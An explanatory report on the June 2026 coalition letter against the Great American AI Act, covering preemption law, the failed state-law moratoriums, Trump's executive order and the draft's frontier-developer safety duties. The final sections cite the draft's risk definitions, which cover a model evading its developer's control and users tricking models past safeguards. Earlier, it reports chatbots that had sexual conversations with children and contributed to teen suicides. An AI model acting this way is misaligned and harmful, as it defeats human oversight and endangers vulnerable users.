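# The June 2026 letter asking Congress to reject the Great American AI Act

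## Federal preemption and the people in the dispute

On 18 June 2026 the advocacy group Demand Progress and more than 130 other organisations wrote to the United States Congress, asking it to reject the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act was a draft law by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have set federal rules for the largest AI developers and, for three years, barred the states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) was addressed to the Senate leaders John Thune and Charles Schumer, the House leaders Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, and the senior members of the relevant committees. The signers, including the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the consumer group Public Citizen, objected mainly to the bar on state law. They said they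 did not oppose national rules, as long as Congress set a minimum and left the states free to go further.

### How federal law overrides state law

The signers feared preemption, the legal term for a federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Preemption rests on the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when state law conflicts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains how courts apply the doctrine.

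When Congress writes the override into the statute, lawyers call it express preemption. When Congress deregulated most air travel in 1978, it also prohibited the states from passing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". A state later tried to enforce guidelines on how airlines advertise their fares. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the clause blocked the guidelines because they referred to fares and would probably affect them. Congress wanted to stop the states from undoing deregulation, and it had not replaced state fare rules with federal ones. A preemption clause can block state law without any federal rule on the same point.

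In other cases the statute does not expressly override the state law, but a court infers the override from the statute's structure and purpose. This is called implied preemption. In a familiar example, plaintiffs sued Honda under state law for selling a car without a driver's-side airbag. The Supreme Court decided in 2000 that the preemption clause in the federal car safety statute did not cover such suits, but it still ruled for Honda. Federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose from a mix of restraints, so that costs would fall and drivers would get used to airbags gradually, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan. Courts also infer preemption where federal regulation fills a whole field, as with nuclear safety, or where nobody could obey both laws at once. The Court's example of such a conflict is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside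 a state ban on those with less than 8%.

The outcome of such cases is hard to predict. Eleven years after the airbag decision, the Court let a similar suit over a rear seatbelt go ahead because regulators had not considered it very important to leave carmakers that choice. Courts are supposed to presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but the Congressional Research Service describes the Supreme Court's use of this presumption as inconsistent, and since 2016 appeals courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express clauses. Much therefore depends on a clause's exact wording. "Related to" displaces a wide range of state law, while "covering", the word in a railway safety statute, displaces it only where federal rules largely take over the same subject. The primer does not include the June draft's phrase, "specifically regulating", among the phrases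 it traces through Supreme Court decisions, so judges would have had to work out much of its reach for themselves.

Federal laws also differ in whether they let states add stricter rules. A law that does is called a federal floor. The federal law on gift card fees and expiry dates is one example. It provides that a state law does not conflict with it just because the state law protects consumers more, so a state can require gift cards to last longer. A federal ceiling forbids such additions. The federal meat inspection statute rules out state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on those words to set aside extra rules that California had imposed on slaughterhouses, even though the slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules.

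The debate over whether federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed or a limit that they cannot predates AI. Supporters of broad preemption usually point to the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that voters can hold them to account more easily, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules overlook. Hung (2026) sides with the opponents in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objecting to the 2025 proposal for a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI laws. Hung argues that the moratorium would have ended the states' role as testing grounds without providing federal oversight in return. The June draft did contain federal requirements, so this objection does not fully apply to it. How far it applies depends on what the states had been doing and whether Congress was likely to do the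 same.

### A draft that nobody had introduced

In June 2026 the Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, so Congress had no bill to vote on. The writers of a discussion draft publish it to collect comments and can still change or abandon any part of it. A member of the House can later introduce the text as a bill by filing it with the chamber. The House then gives the bill a number and sends it to one or more committees, which can hold hearings on it, amend it and send it on for a vote.

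Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. They released it to gather feedback before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft is 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). A day after the release, the law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the sponsors had not yet introduced it.

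The organisers' press release, Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), wrongly describes the Act as "introduced" by the two representatives. The letter itself correctly calls it a "discussion draft". The difference affects what "reject" could mean, because Thune and Johnson had no vote to schedule or cancel, but it does not affect the argument about what the text would do. In practice, the signers were answering the sponsors' request for comments with an outright rejection, addressed to congressional leaders instead of the sponsors. Five weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill.

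### Why the states write most of the rules

Most AI products cross state lines, which would ordinarily make them a federal matter. But Congress has found a general AI law hard to write, and Center Forward (2026) noted in an April briefing that it had not enacted one. States have acted instead. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, that by June they were passing or debating rules on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

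The best recent count of new state AI laws comes from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University. Its director, Brennen (2026), found 109 in 29 states by 1 July 2026, excluding 28 on data centres, in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The pace was slightly slower than in 2025, when states had passed 121 AI laws by the same date and finished the year with 159, in 46 states. The final figure for 2026 will be higher than 109. Ten of the states without a new AI law were still in session in July, including California, which has since enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas of people, as Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

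Other trackers define an "AI law" differently. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, had counted 136 enacted laws by late 2025, according to a policy memo from the Institute for Family Studies (2026). All the trackers agree that far more bills fail than pass. In MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the number of bills rises from under 200 in 2023 to over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states for 2026. Together with Brennen's count of 109 laws, that figure suggests that about one bill in fourteen had become law by the middle of the year, though the two sources count slightly differently.

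People who want preemption tend to quote the number of bills. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, cited 1,200 of them as evidence of "fifty different directions", and the Institute for Family Studies replied that few had become law. The bills also cover different subjects. In 2025 a fifth of them concerned how government agencies buy, use and oversee AI, according to *More than 1000 AI bills later*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Such rules mostly bind the state itself.

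The laws that do bind companies have grown narrower. Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared in 2026, one of the clearest changes Brennen records for that year. Colorado sharply cut back its 2024 law, the best-known example. Companion chatbots became the busiest topic, with more than 100 bills and 14 new laws, which came from both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states. At least six laws restrict how health insurers use AI. Connecticut and Nebraska acted on prices that software adjusts in real time.

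Laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models are much rarer. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, requiring these developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess the gravest risks and report serious incidents. Illinois followed in 2026 and added a yearly outside audit. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only these three states.

Companies have a real complaint about inconsistent state laws. Engine, which writes from the standpoint of startups, says that a firm with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, and that this is a bigger problem than any single rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the technology trade group that published Jones, makes the same case about varying definitions and enforcement standards. Both speak for businesses that would save money under a uniform rule, but the state laws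 do differ. The new chatbot laws, for instance, share a common core but differ on age checks and parental supervision.

Those rules, however, apply to products that people already use. According to its sponsors, the June draft would have stopped states only from regulating how companies develop AI, not how they deploy it. Most of the patchwork is in the area the draft was supposed to leave alone. In the area it was supposed to cover, there were three similar state laws on frontier developers and various others whose status was debatable. That weakens the case for urgency, but it doesn't remove the worry that more states would follow Illinois, each with its own additions.

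### The sponsors, the organisers and the attorneys general

Before the draft, Obernolte, who represents a district in southern California, had done more work on AI than almost anyone else in the House. He chaired its bipartisan AI task force, which published its report in December 2024. He sits on the Science, Space, and Technology Committee and on Energy and Commerce, the committee with the broadest authority over technology companies. Trahan, from Massachusetts, is also a member of Energy and Commerce. Her earlier work on technology dealt mainly with data privacy and the transparency of online platforms.

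Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined them in releasing the draft. The six members, three from each party, were not equally committed. In the statements Representative Jay Obernolte's office published, Houchin warned that fifty different state laws would leave the country behind China. Peters called the draft an encouraging first step and said he wanted to hear how the people affected felt about it. Preemption was especially awkward for Trahan. Roll Call, which covers Congress, reported when the draft was released that the idea had already brought her significant pushback.

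Demand Progress campaigns through petitions and open letters, and asks its supporters for small donations. It is a 501(c)(4) non-profit under American tax law, which means it can lobby without a fixed limit but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. Its sister body, the Demand Progress Education Fund, is a 501(c)(3) charity, so gifts to it are deductible but the law restricts its lobbying. The two work closely together, and Colin McGlynn, the Education Fund's adviser on AI policy, speaks for the campaign in the June press release.

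The group had organised against preemption twice before. In May 2025 it gathered more than 140 organisations to oppose the ten-year moratorium, as Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* recounts. When supporters of preemption later tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill, it brought together more than 250, including the software organisation Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for the appeal in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*. The June 2026 coalition was the smallest of the three, though its organisers had only two weeks between the draft's release and the letter.

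Much of the dispute concerns state attorneys general, who belong to neither camp. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected in most states, who brings cases to enforce its laws on matters such as consumer fraud and civil rights. In 2023, 54 attorneys general from states and territories called on Congress to study AI's harm to children. When an attorney general sues a company under a state statute, the company can argue preemption, meaning that federal law has displaced the statute. The state may have to win that argument before a court rules on what the company did. *Preemption*, a page by the National Association of Attorneys General, ranks the question among the most important that attorneys general's offices litigate. The signers of the June letter feared that the cost of litigating preemption would by itself discourage states from suing. They also acknowledged that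 the June draft would have given attorneys general a new power to enforce its federal rules on the largest developers.

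## Attempts to block state AI laws, May 2025 to May 2026

Before the June draft, supporters in Congress twice attached a measure blocking state AI laws to a large bill that members wanted to pass for other reasons. Both times, Congress removed the measure before the bill became law. President Trump then tried to block state AI laws on his own, but most of what he wanted to do still required legislation.

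### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans were drafting Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Section 43201(c) of the original text, which Hung quotes, provided that "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Automated decision systems are programs that make or help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. States could have kept their AI laws but could not have enforced them. The clause did not distinguish between building a model and using one, so it would have blocked enforcement of rules on chatbots and hiring software as well as rules for the companies that train the largest models.

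The drafters changed the text before the House voted. In the version that DLA Piper analysed, the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". The second phrase narrowed the ban very little, since few commercial AI products stay inside one state. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* that the drafters also exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. This was a bigger concession, because it let states keep prosecuting people for crimes committed with AI. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

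Supporters had chosen the budget bill because a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Senate's rules limit reconciliation bills to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on enforcing state laws doesn't obviously do either. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who favoured the ban, told reporters that he was unsure it could get through, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that AI "doesn't understand state borders", which makes it a matter for Congress under its power over interstate commerce.

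To deal with the procedural problem, Senate Republicans made the ten-year moratorium a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet in places without it. In theory, a state could keep its AI laws under their text of 5 June by turning the money down. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which had written the text, warned in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that the condition could affect whether states took part in BEAD at all. The new broadband money came to $500 million, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

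Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. In the White House, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, also supported it.

### The first coalition letter

On 19 May, three days before the House vote, Demand Progress and more than 140 other groups asked House leaders to drop the moratorium. The National Consumer Law Center's copy of the letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), lists signers including the SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers, National Nurses United, Mozilla, the Brennan Center for Justice and a branding company. The signers expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill.

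They argued that states led by both parties had acted because Congress had not, and cited Kentucky, Ohio, North Dakota and New Jersey as states that had considered AI laws. They named attorneys general in Texas, Alabama, California and elsewhere who had shown interest in AI cases under their states' laws, which the moratorium would have blocked. In response to the claim that regulation slows innovation, they wrote that people adopt a new technology sooner when they can trust it, and gave the car as an example.

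The letter's strongest phrase, "total immunity", was an overstatement. The signers themselves wrote as if general laws, such as those on negligence and discrimination, would still apply to AI companies. They argued more carefully that regulators would struggle to enforce those laws if states could no longer make companies disclose how their systems work. This argument is better because it doesn't depend on the moratorium abolishing every remedy.

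### What the 99–1 vote shows

In the Senate, the moratorium's main advocate was Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of its main Republican critics, thought it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, the two reached a compromise that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes Cantwell calling the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies" and reports her saying that it would have shielded AI and social media firms from lawsuits.

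Blackburn then dropped the compromise. On the evening of 30 June she joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it early the next morning by 99 votes to 1. On 4 July Trump signed the budget bill, which contained no limit on state AI laws.

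Opponents of preemption have cited that vote count ever since. In December 2025 a group of whistleblower organisations told congressional leaders that it reflected "bipartisan consensus that preemption is the wrong approach". Their letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), treats a vote on one provision as a rejection of preemption in general, which the record of that night doesn't support.

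Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. He had withdrawn the compromise amendment and, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Once he had given up, other supporters had little reason to vote publicly for a moratorium that was going to fail. The only vote against removing it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed Trump's wider bill, so his vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium.

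The amendment's two leading sponsors did not oppose federal rules in principle either. Blackburn said that Congress should not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive" laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. In March 2026 she released a draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would override conflicting state laws, according to a June 2026 commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom in the WLF Legal Pulse, a Washington Legal Foundation blog. Cantwell said afterward that the vote on the amendment left room for a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

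Still, the opposition was real and crossed party lines. Cruz blamed China, California's governor and "radical left-wing groups" for the defeat, but Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also objected. The vote is good evidence that a ban with no federal rules in its place could not survive without its sponsor's support, but weak evidence about preemption combined with federal rules. A vote on the five-year compromise would have shown more about where senators stood, but it never took place.

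### The defence bill

Supporters next tried to use the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that authorises military programmes. Congress passes it every year, which makes it attractive for measures that might fail by themselves. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the defence bill. Unlike the budget bill, however, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore the support of some Democrats.

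A coalition of technology companies pushed for the measure with Sacks's backing (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted it in the bill. In November Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and that Congress could put it into the defence bill or pass it separately.

There is no legal wording to compare with the moratorium's. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted in early December that it was still unclear what the text would have said. Nobody outside the negotiations could say how long the ban would last, which laws it would cover or whether federal rules would come with it.

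This makes the second coalition letter harder to assess than the first. Demand Progress sent it on 19 November on behalf of more than 250 groups and named five signers besides itself. Mozilla, Friends of the Earth and the Children's Advocacy Institute had also signed in May, but SAG-AFTRA and the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, had not. The coalition had grown by over a hundred groups in six months, but its case had hardly changed, and the letter repeated word for word a passage from May listing harms that ranged from rent-setting software to cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May the signers were describing a public text, whereas their November warning that Congress would invalidate even uncontroversial protections was a guess, though a reasonable one given the breadth of the moratorium.

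The organisers changed their emphasis between May and November. In May Emily Peterson-Cassin, who spoke for Demand Progress both times, mentioned deepfakes, self-harm and software that decides who gets health care. In November she talked mainly about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children and contributed to teenagers' suicides. She also cited the Senate vote as proof that Congress had "overwhelmingly rejected this kind of ban".

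Ten groups and seven individuals, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, signed the whistleblower organisations' letter of 2 December, which made a more specific argument. Many state laws protect employees who report a violation of law. If Congress stopped the states from regulating AI, there would be fewer violations to report, so those protections would seldom apply. California's 2025 law for frontier developers also protects employees who report catastrophic risks even if nobody has broken a law, and preemption could remove that protection too. The signers supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but they said in advance that they would not accept it in exchange for preemption, because preemption would remove the rules that make whistleblowing useful.

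On the day of that letter, Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that its supporters were looking elsewhere. The timing makes it unlikely that the letter changed anything. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that had fought the measure, credits a broad coalition of parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers with its removal. The number of opponents in Congress also explains much of the outcome. Democrats opposed the measure, as did several Republican lawmakers and governors. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called it "a terrible provision", according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

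Congressional leaders published the final text of the defence bill on 7 December without preemption. The bill became law that month with a title on AI and other emerging technologies, so members had been willing to legislate on AI in it but had not agreed on overriding the states. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* calls the omission possibly a bigger blow to the industry than the summer's defeat.

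### Trump's December 2025 order

Trump had a draft executive order by November, but Republican leaders reportedly asked him to hold it back while they tried to block state AI laws through the defence bill. In a letter of 26 November, Matsui (2025) and other members of Congress objected to both plans and described the draft order as an attempt to use federal money and preemption doctrine against the states' decisions. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

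A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal state law. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), published a week later by the law firm ZwillGen, noted that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress stepped in. The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) instructs agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and argue that existing federal law already overrides their rules.

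Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt, or that are "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's view. The first ground relies on a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress as limiting what states may do to that commerce even when Congress has passed no law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expected the administration to use this argument and to include among its targets Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law Trump named in the order.

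The attorney general created the task force on time in a 9 January memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado over a state law due to take effect on 30 June. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the day the department intervened, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung counts this as the task force's first win.

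The case is a modest precedent for preemption. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring and permitting discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). That argument would not work against most state AI laws, which have nothing to do with discrimination. The state had also agreed to the pause instead of fighting it. The task force's role in the case is unclear, as the department's announcement did not mention the task force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), officials present the case as a fight against "woke DEI ideology" and say little about uniform national rules.

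In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its opinion in someone else's lawsuit. In both cases a private company had sued first. Jung thinks the department would find it harder to bring cases on its own. Lawsuits also challenge only one law at a time.

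The Minnesota filing is also relevant to how the order treats child safety laws. Trump exempted these laws in section 8, where the exemption limits only the legislation that his advisers could propose to Congress. Nothing in the order keeps the task force from challenging a state law that protects children. ZwillGen's summary makes a common mistake by describing child safety laws as exempt from the administration's preemption efforts in general.

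#### Broadband money and the agencies

The order also revived the Senate's idea of using broadband funds. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with a law on that list were to lose access to BEAD money left over after the main round of network building, as far as federal law allowed. About $21 billion remained, roughly forty times the new funding the Senate had used in June 2025. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Under those conditions, a state that had already passed such a law could keep its grant by promising not to enforce the law while it received the money.

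Both the list and the broadband rules were due on 11 March. Five days earlier, Commerce's telecommunications office said it needed more time for the broadband rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). By late June the department had published neither. In September the office announced that part of the $21 billion would go to homes and businesses that still had no service, and postponed its guidance on other uses until it knew how much serving them would cost. That process could take up to 277 days, running into June 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). One outside expert estimated the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. Spending more on these places will leave less money to withhold from states over their AI laws.

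The Federal Communications Commission had to consider whether to override conflicting state laws with a national disclosure standard for AI models. Its deadline depended on Commerce's list, so the delay to the list held up the commission too.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) missed its March deadline and published a proposed policy statement in July. The FTC argues that federal law already forbids companies to deceive consumers, and that a company deceives them if it secretly distorts its AI's answers for ideological ends. A state law that forces such distortion would then conflict with federal law. According to FTC (2026), Colorado's law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This argument relies on a broad view of both deception and implied preemption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in its comments (EFF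 2026) that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and does not bind a court. Colorado's legislature had also already repealed the provision that the FTC was attacking, the news service Stateline reported.

White House officials also called legislators in Republican states directly to get AI bills changed, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). These calls require neither a statute nor a court ruling, but they work on one bill at a time and mostly with political allies. Although the order has stood as an instruction to the executive branch, its results have been slower and narrower than its deadlines suggested, and none gave companies a uniform national rule.

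### The White House framework

In the order, Trump had asked Kratsios and Sacks for a legislative proposal, and on 20 March 2026 the White House released their National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It has four pages and 27 recommendations, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework did not itself change the law. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* emphasises that the administration had mostly set out strategy in its earlier AI documents, but used this one to ask Congress for specific legislation.

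Kratsios and Sacks proposed blocking state laws more selectively than the moratorium would have. They would have let states keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control over how their own agencies use AI. But they wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which they called an inherently interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They also wanted to stop states from penalising developers for what other people do with their models, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it.

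The plan offered the states little in return. Kratsios and Sacks recommended age checks and other protections for children, but they opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI. Their main request on the dangers of the most powerful models was that national security agencies understand and plan for those dangers. They did not propose making developers publish safety plans or report incidents, which California and New York already required. Blackburn had objected the previous summer that Congress should not remove state protections before putting federal ones in place, and her objection still applied to much of the plan.

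The framework's most influential idea was its separation of AI development from AI use, which Obernolte and Trahan also made the basis of their draft. They also needed something to offer Democrats, whose votes a preemption bill needed to pass the Senate.

### The letter to Trahan

By mid-May 2026, the press was reporting that Obernolte and Trahan were close to an agreement that might block AI laws in California and New York. Trahan had told a reporter that it could come within days. On 21 May, the Tech Oversight Project and 46 other organisations, including Demand Progress, asked her to leave the negotiations and say publicly that she would not support a federal AI bill that preempts state law.

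This coalition wrote only to Trahan, whom it regarded as an ally, while earlier coalitions had written to leaders of Congress. In the letter, which Tech Oversight Project (2026) published, the signers recalled that Trahan had helped them defeat the moratorium and warned that a deal would "irrevocably mar" her record. They described Obernolte as the leader of the administration's effort in the House. They also said that Leading the Future, a political committee with backers from OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterm elections to promote preemption.

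Only 11 of the 47 signers had also signed the May 2025 letter. Most of the others were groups of parents, abuse survivors and campaigners against trafficking or online harm, many of whom knew Trahan from her work on children's safety. The SEIU and most of the other unions from the first letter were absent. In keeping with their causes, the signers said that preemption could threaten Massachusetts's law against sexual deepfakes and state "Kids Code" laws, which require companies to design online services with children's safety in mind. Like the November coalition, they were objecting to a text they had not seen, and their examples concerned how people use AI and online services, not how companies build models.

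They offered to work with Trahan on minimum federal standards that states could exceed, an approach Demand Progress and its allies would also accept in June. Trahan stayed in the talks, and two weeks later she and Obernolte published their draft.

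## What the June 2026 draft asked of AI companies

Obernolte and Trahan offered new federal safety duties for the largest developers in exchange for blocking state laws on AI development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as moving California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 to the federal level, and says state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards. The duties are in Title I of the bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Some are stricter than anything in the three state laws, while others leave out things that California already requires.

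Title I fills about a third of the draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the rest, which is largely studies, grants and prize competitions. The workforce title would have made employers disclose in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor, and estimate its share of the job losses. It would also have directed the Labor Department to forecast employment in at least 15 "AI-sensitive" occupations and to study ways to help displaced workers. The cybersecurity title would have extended until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about threats. It would also have required large frontier developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. The research title would have given the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers data and computing power, a basis in law.

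### Which companies and which risks

The draft would have placed no new safety duties on most AI companies. It covered frontier developers, meaning companies that developed frontier models and had more than $50 million in gross revenue the year before, counting affiliates. Frontier models were general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning. Companies with revenue above $500 million were large frontier developers. All frontier developers would have had to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, but only the large ones would have needed a published safety plan and an auditor.

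The state laws have no $50 million minimum. This difference matters even though few companies can afford to train a frontier model, because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it earns much. The draft would have exempted such a laboratory even from reporting an accident.

The duties concerned catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result from a model giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would fall far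 outside this definition, although such cases had become central to the campaign against preemption.

The states use the same figures but require the harm to come from a single incident. The draft had no such limit, so it could have covered a series of smaller cyberattacks that together caused $1 billion in damage.

### Safety plans, model reports and incidents

Section 111 would have given each large frontier developer a year to publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have had to describe how the company decides which abilities make a model dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have had to cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Section 111 prescribed these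 topics but let each company set its own risk thresholds. The company would then have had to "comply with" its framework, so a voluntary promise would have become a legal obligation.

A company could change its framework. If the change was significant, it had 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The draft would have required every frontier developer to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of its release. The report would have included routine details, such as the languages the model supports, and more useful information on the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside testers' involvement. Companies could have redacted trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they justified the redactions and kept the unredacted report for five years.

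Frontier developers would also have had 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have had 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Trahan's summary says this urgent report would go to CAISI, but the bill text does not. Reportable incidents included theft of model weights, loss of control of a model and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that last phrase might cover every time a user tricks a model into answering a forbidden question. CAISI could have received far more reports than it could use unless the Commerce Department narrowed the phrase by regulation.

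Each violation of section 111 could cost up to $1 million, and each day counted as a new violation. A company that published its framework a month late could therefore owe about $30 million. A court could also order it to comply.

Sections 111 and 112 were to expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have had the first year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so without renewal those two duties would have applied for about two years. The bar on state laws had the same expiry date but would have started without the one-year delay.

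### Private auditors

Section 112 went furthest beyond existing state law. Under it, CAISI would have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check the large frontier developers. Trahan's office argued that private organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator and can keep up with the companies they inspect.

An applicant for an IVO licence would have had to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, its procedure for prescribing and checking corrective action, and how it would keep pace with new technology. CAISI could have approved the plan only if it was adequate to ensure that the models the IVO audited reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would have had to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models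 it had verified turned out to fall short of that level. The last ground would have given IVOs a reason to be strict, but the drafters also gave them broad immunity from lawsuits, which would have weakened that incentive.

Each large frontier developer would have had to hire an IVO within a year and then every six months, and to give the IVO access to its records, staff and systems. The IVO would have checked whether the company had followed the law and its own framework. It would also have had the much harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

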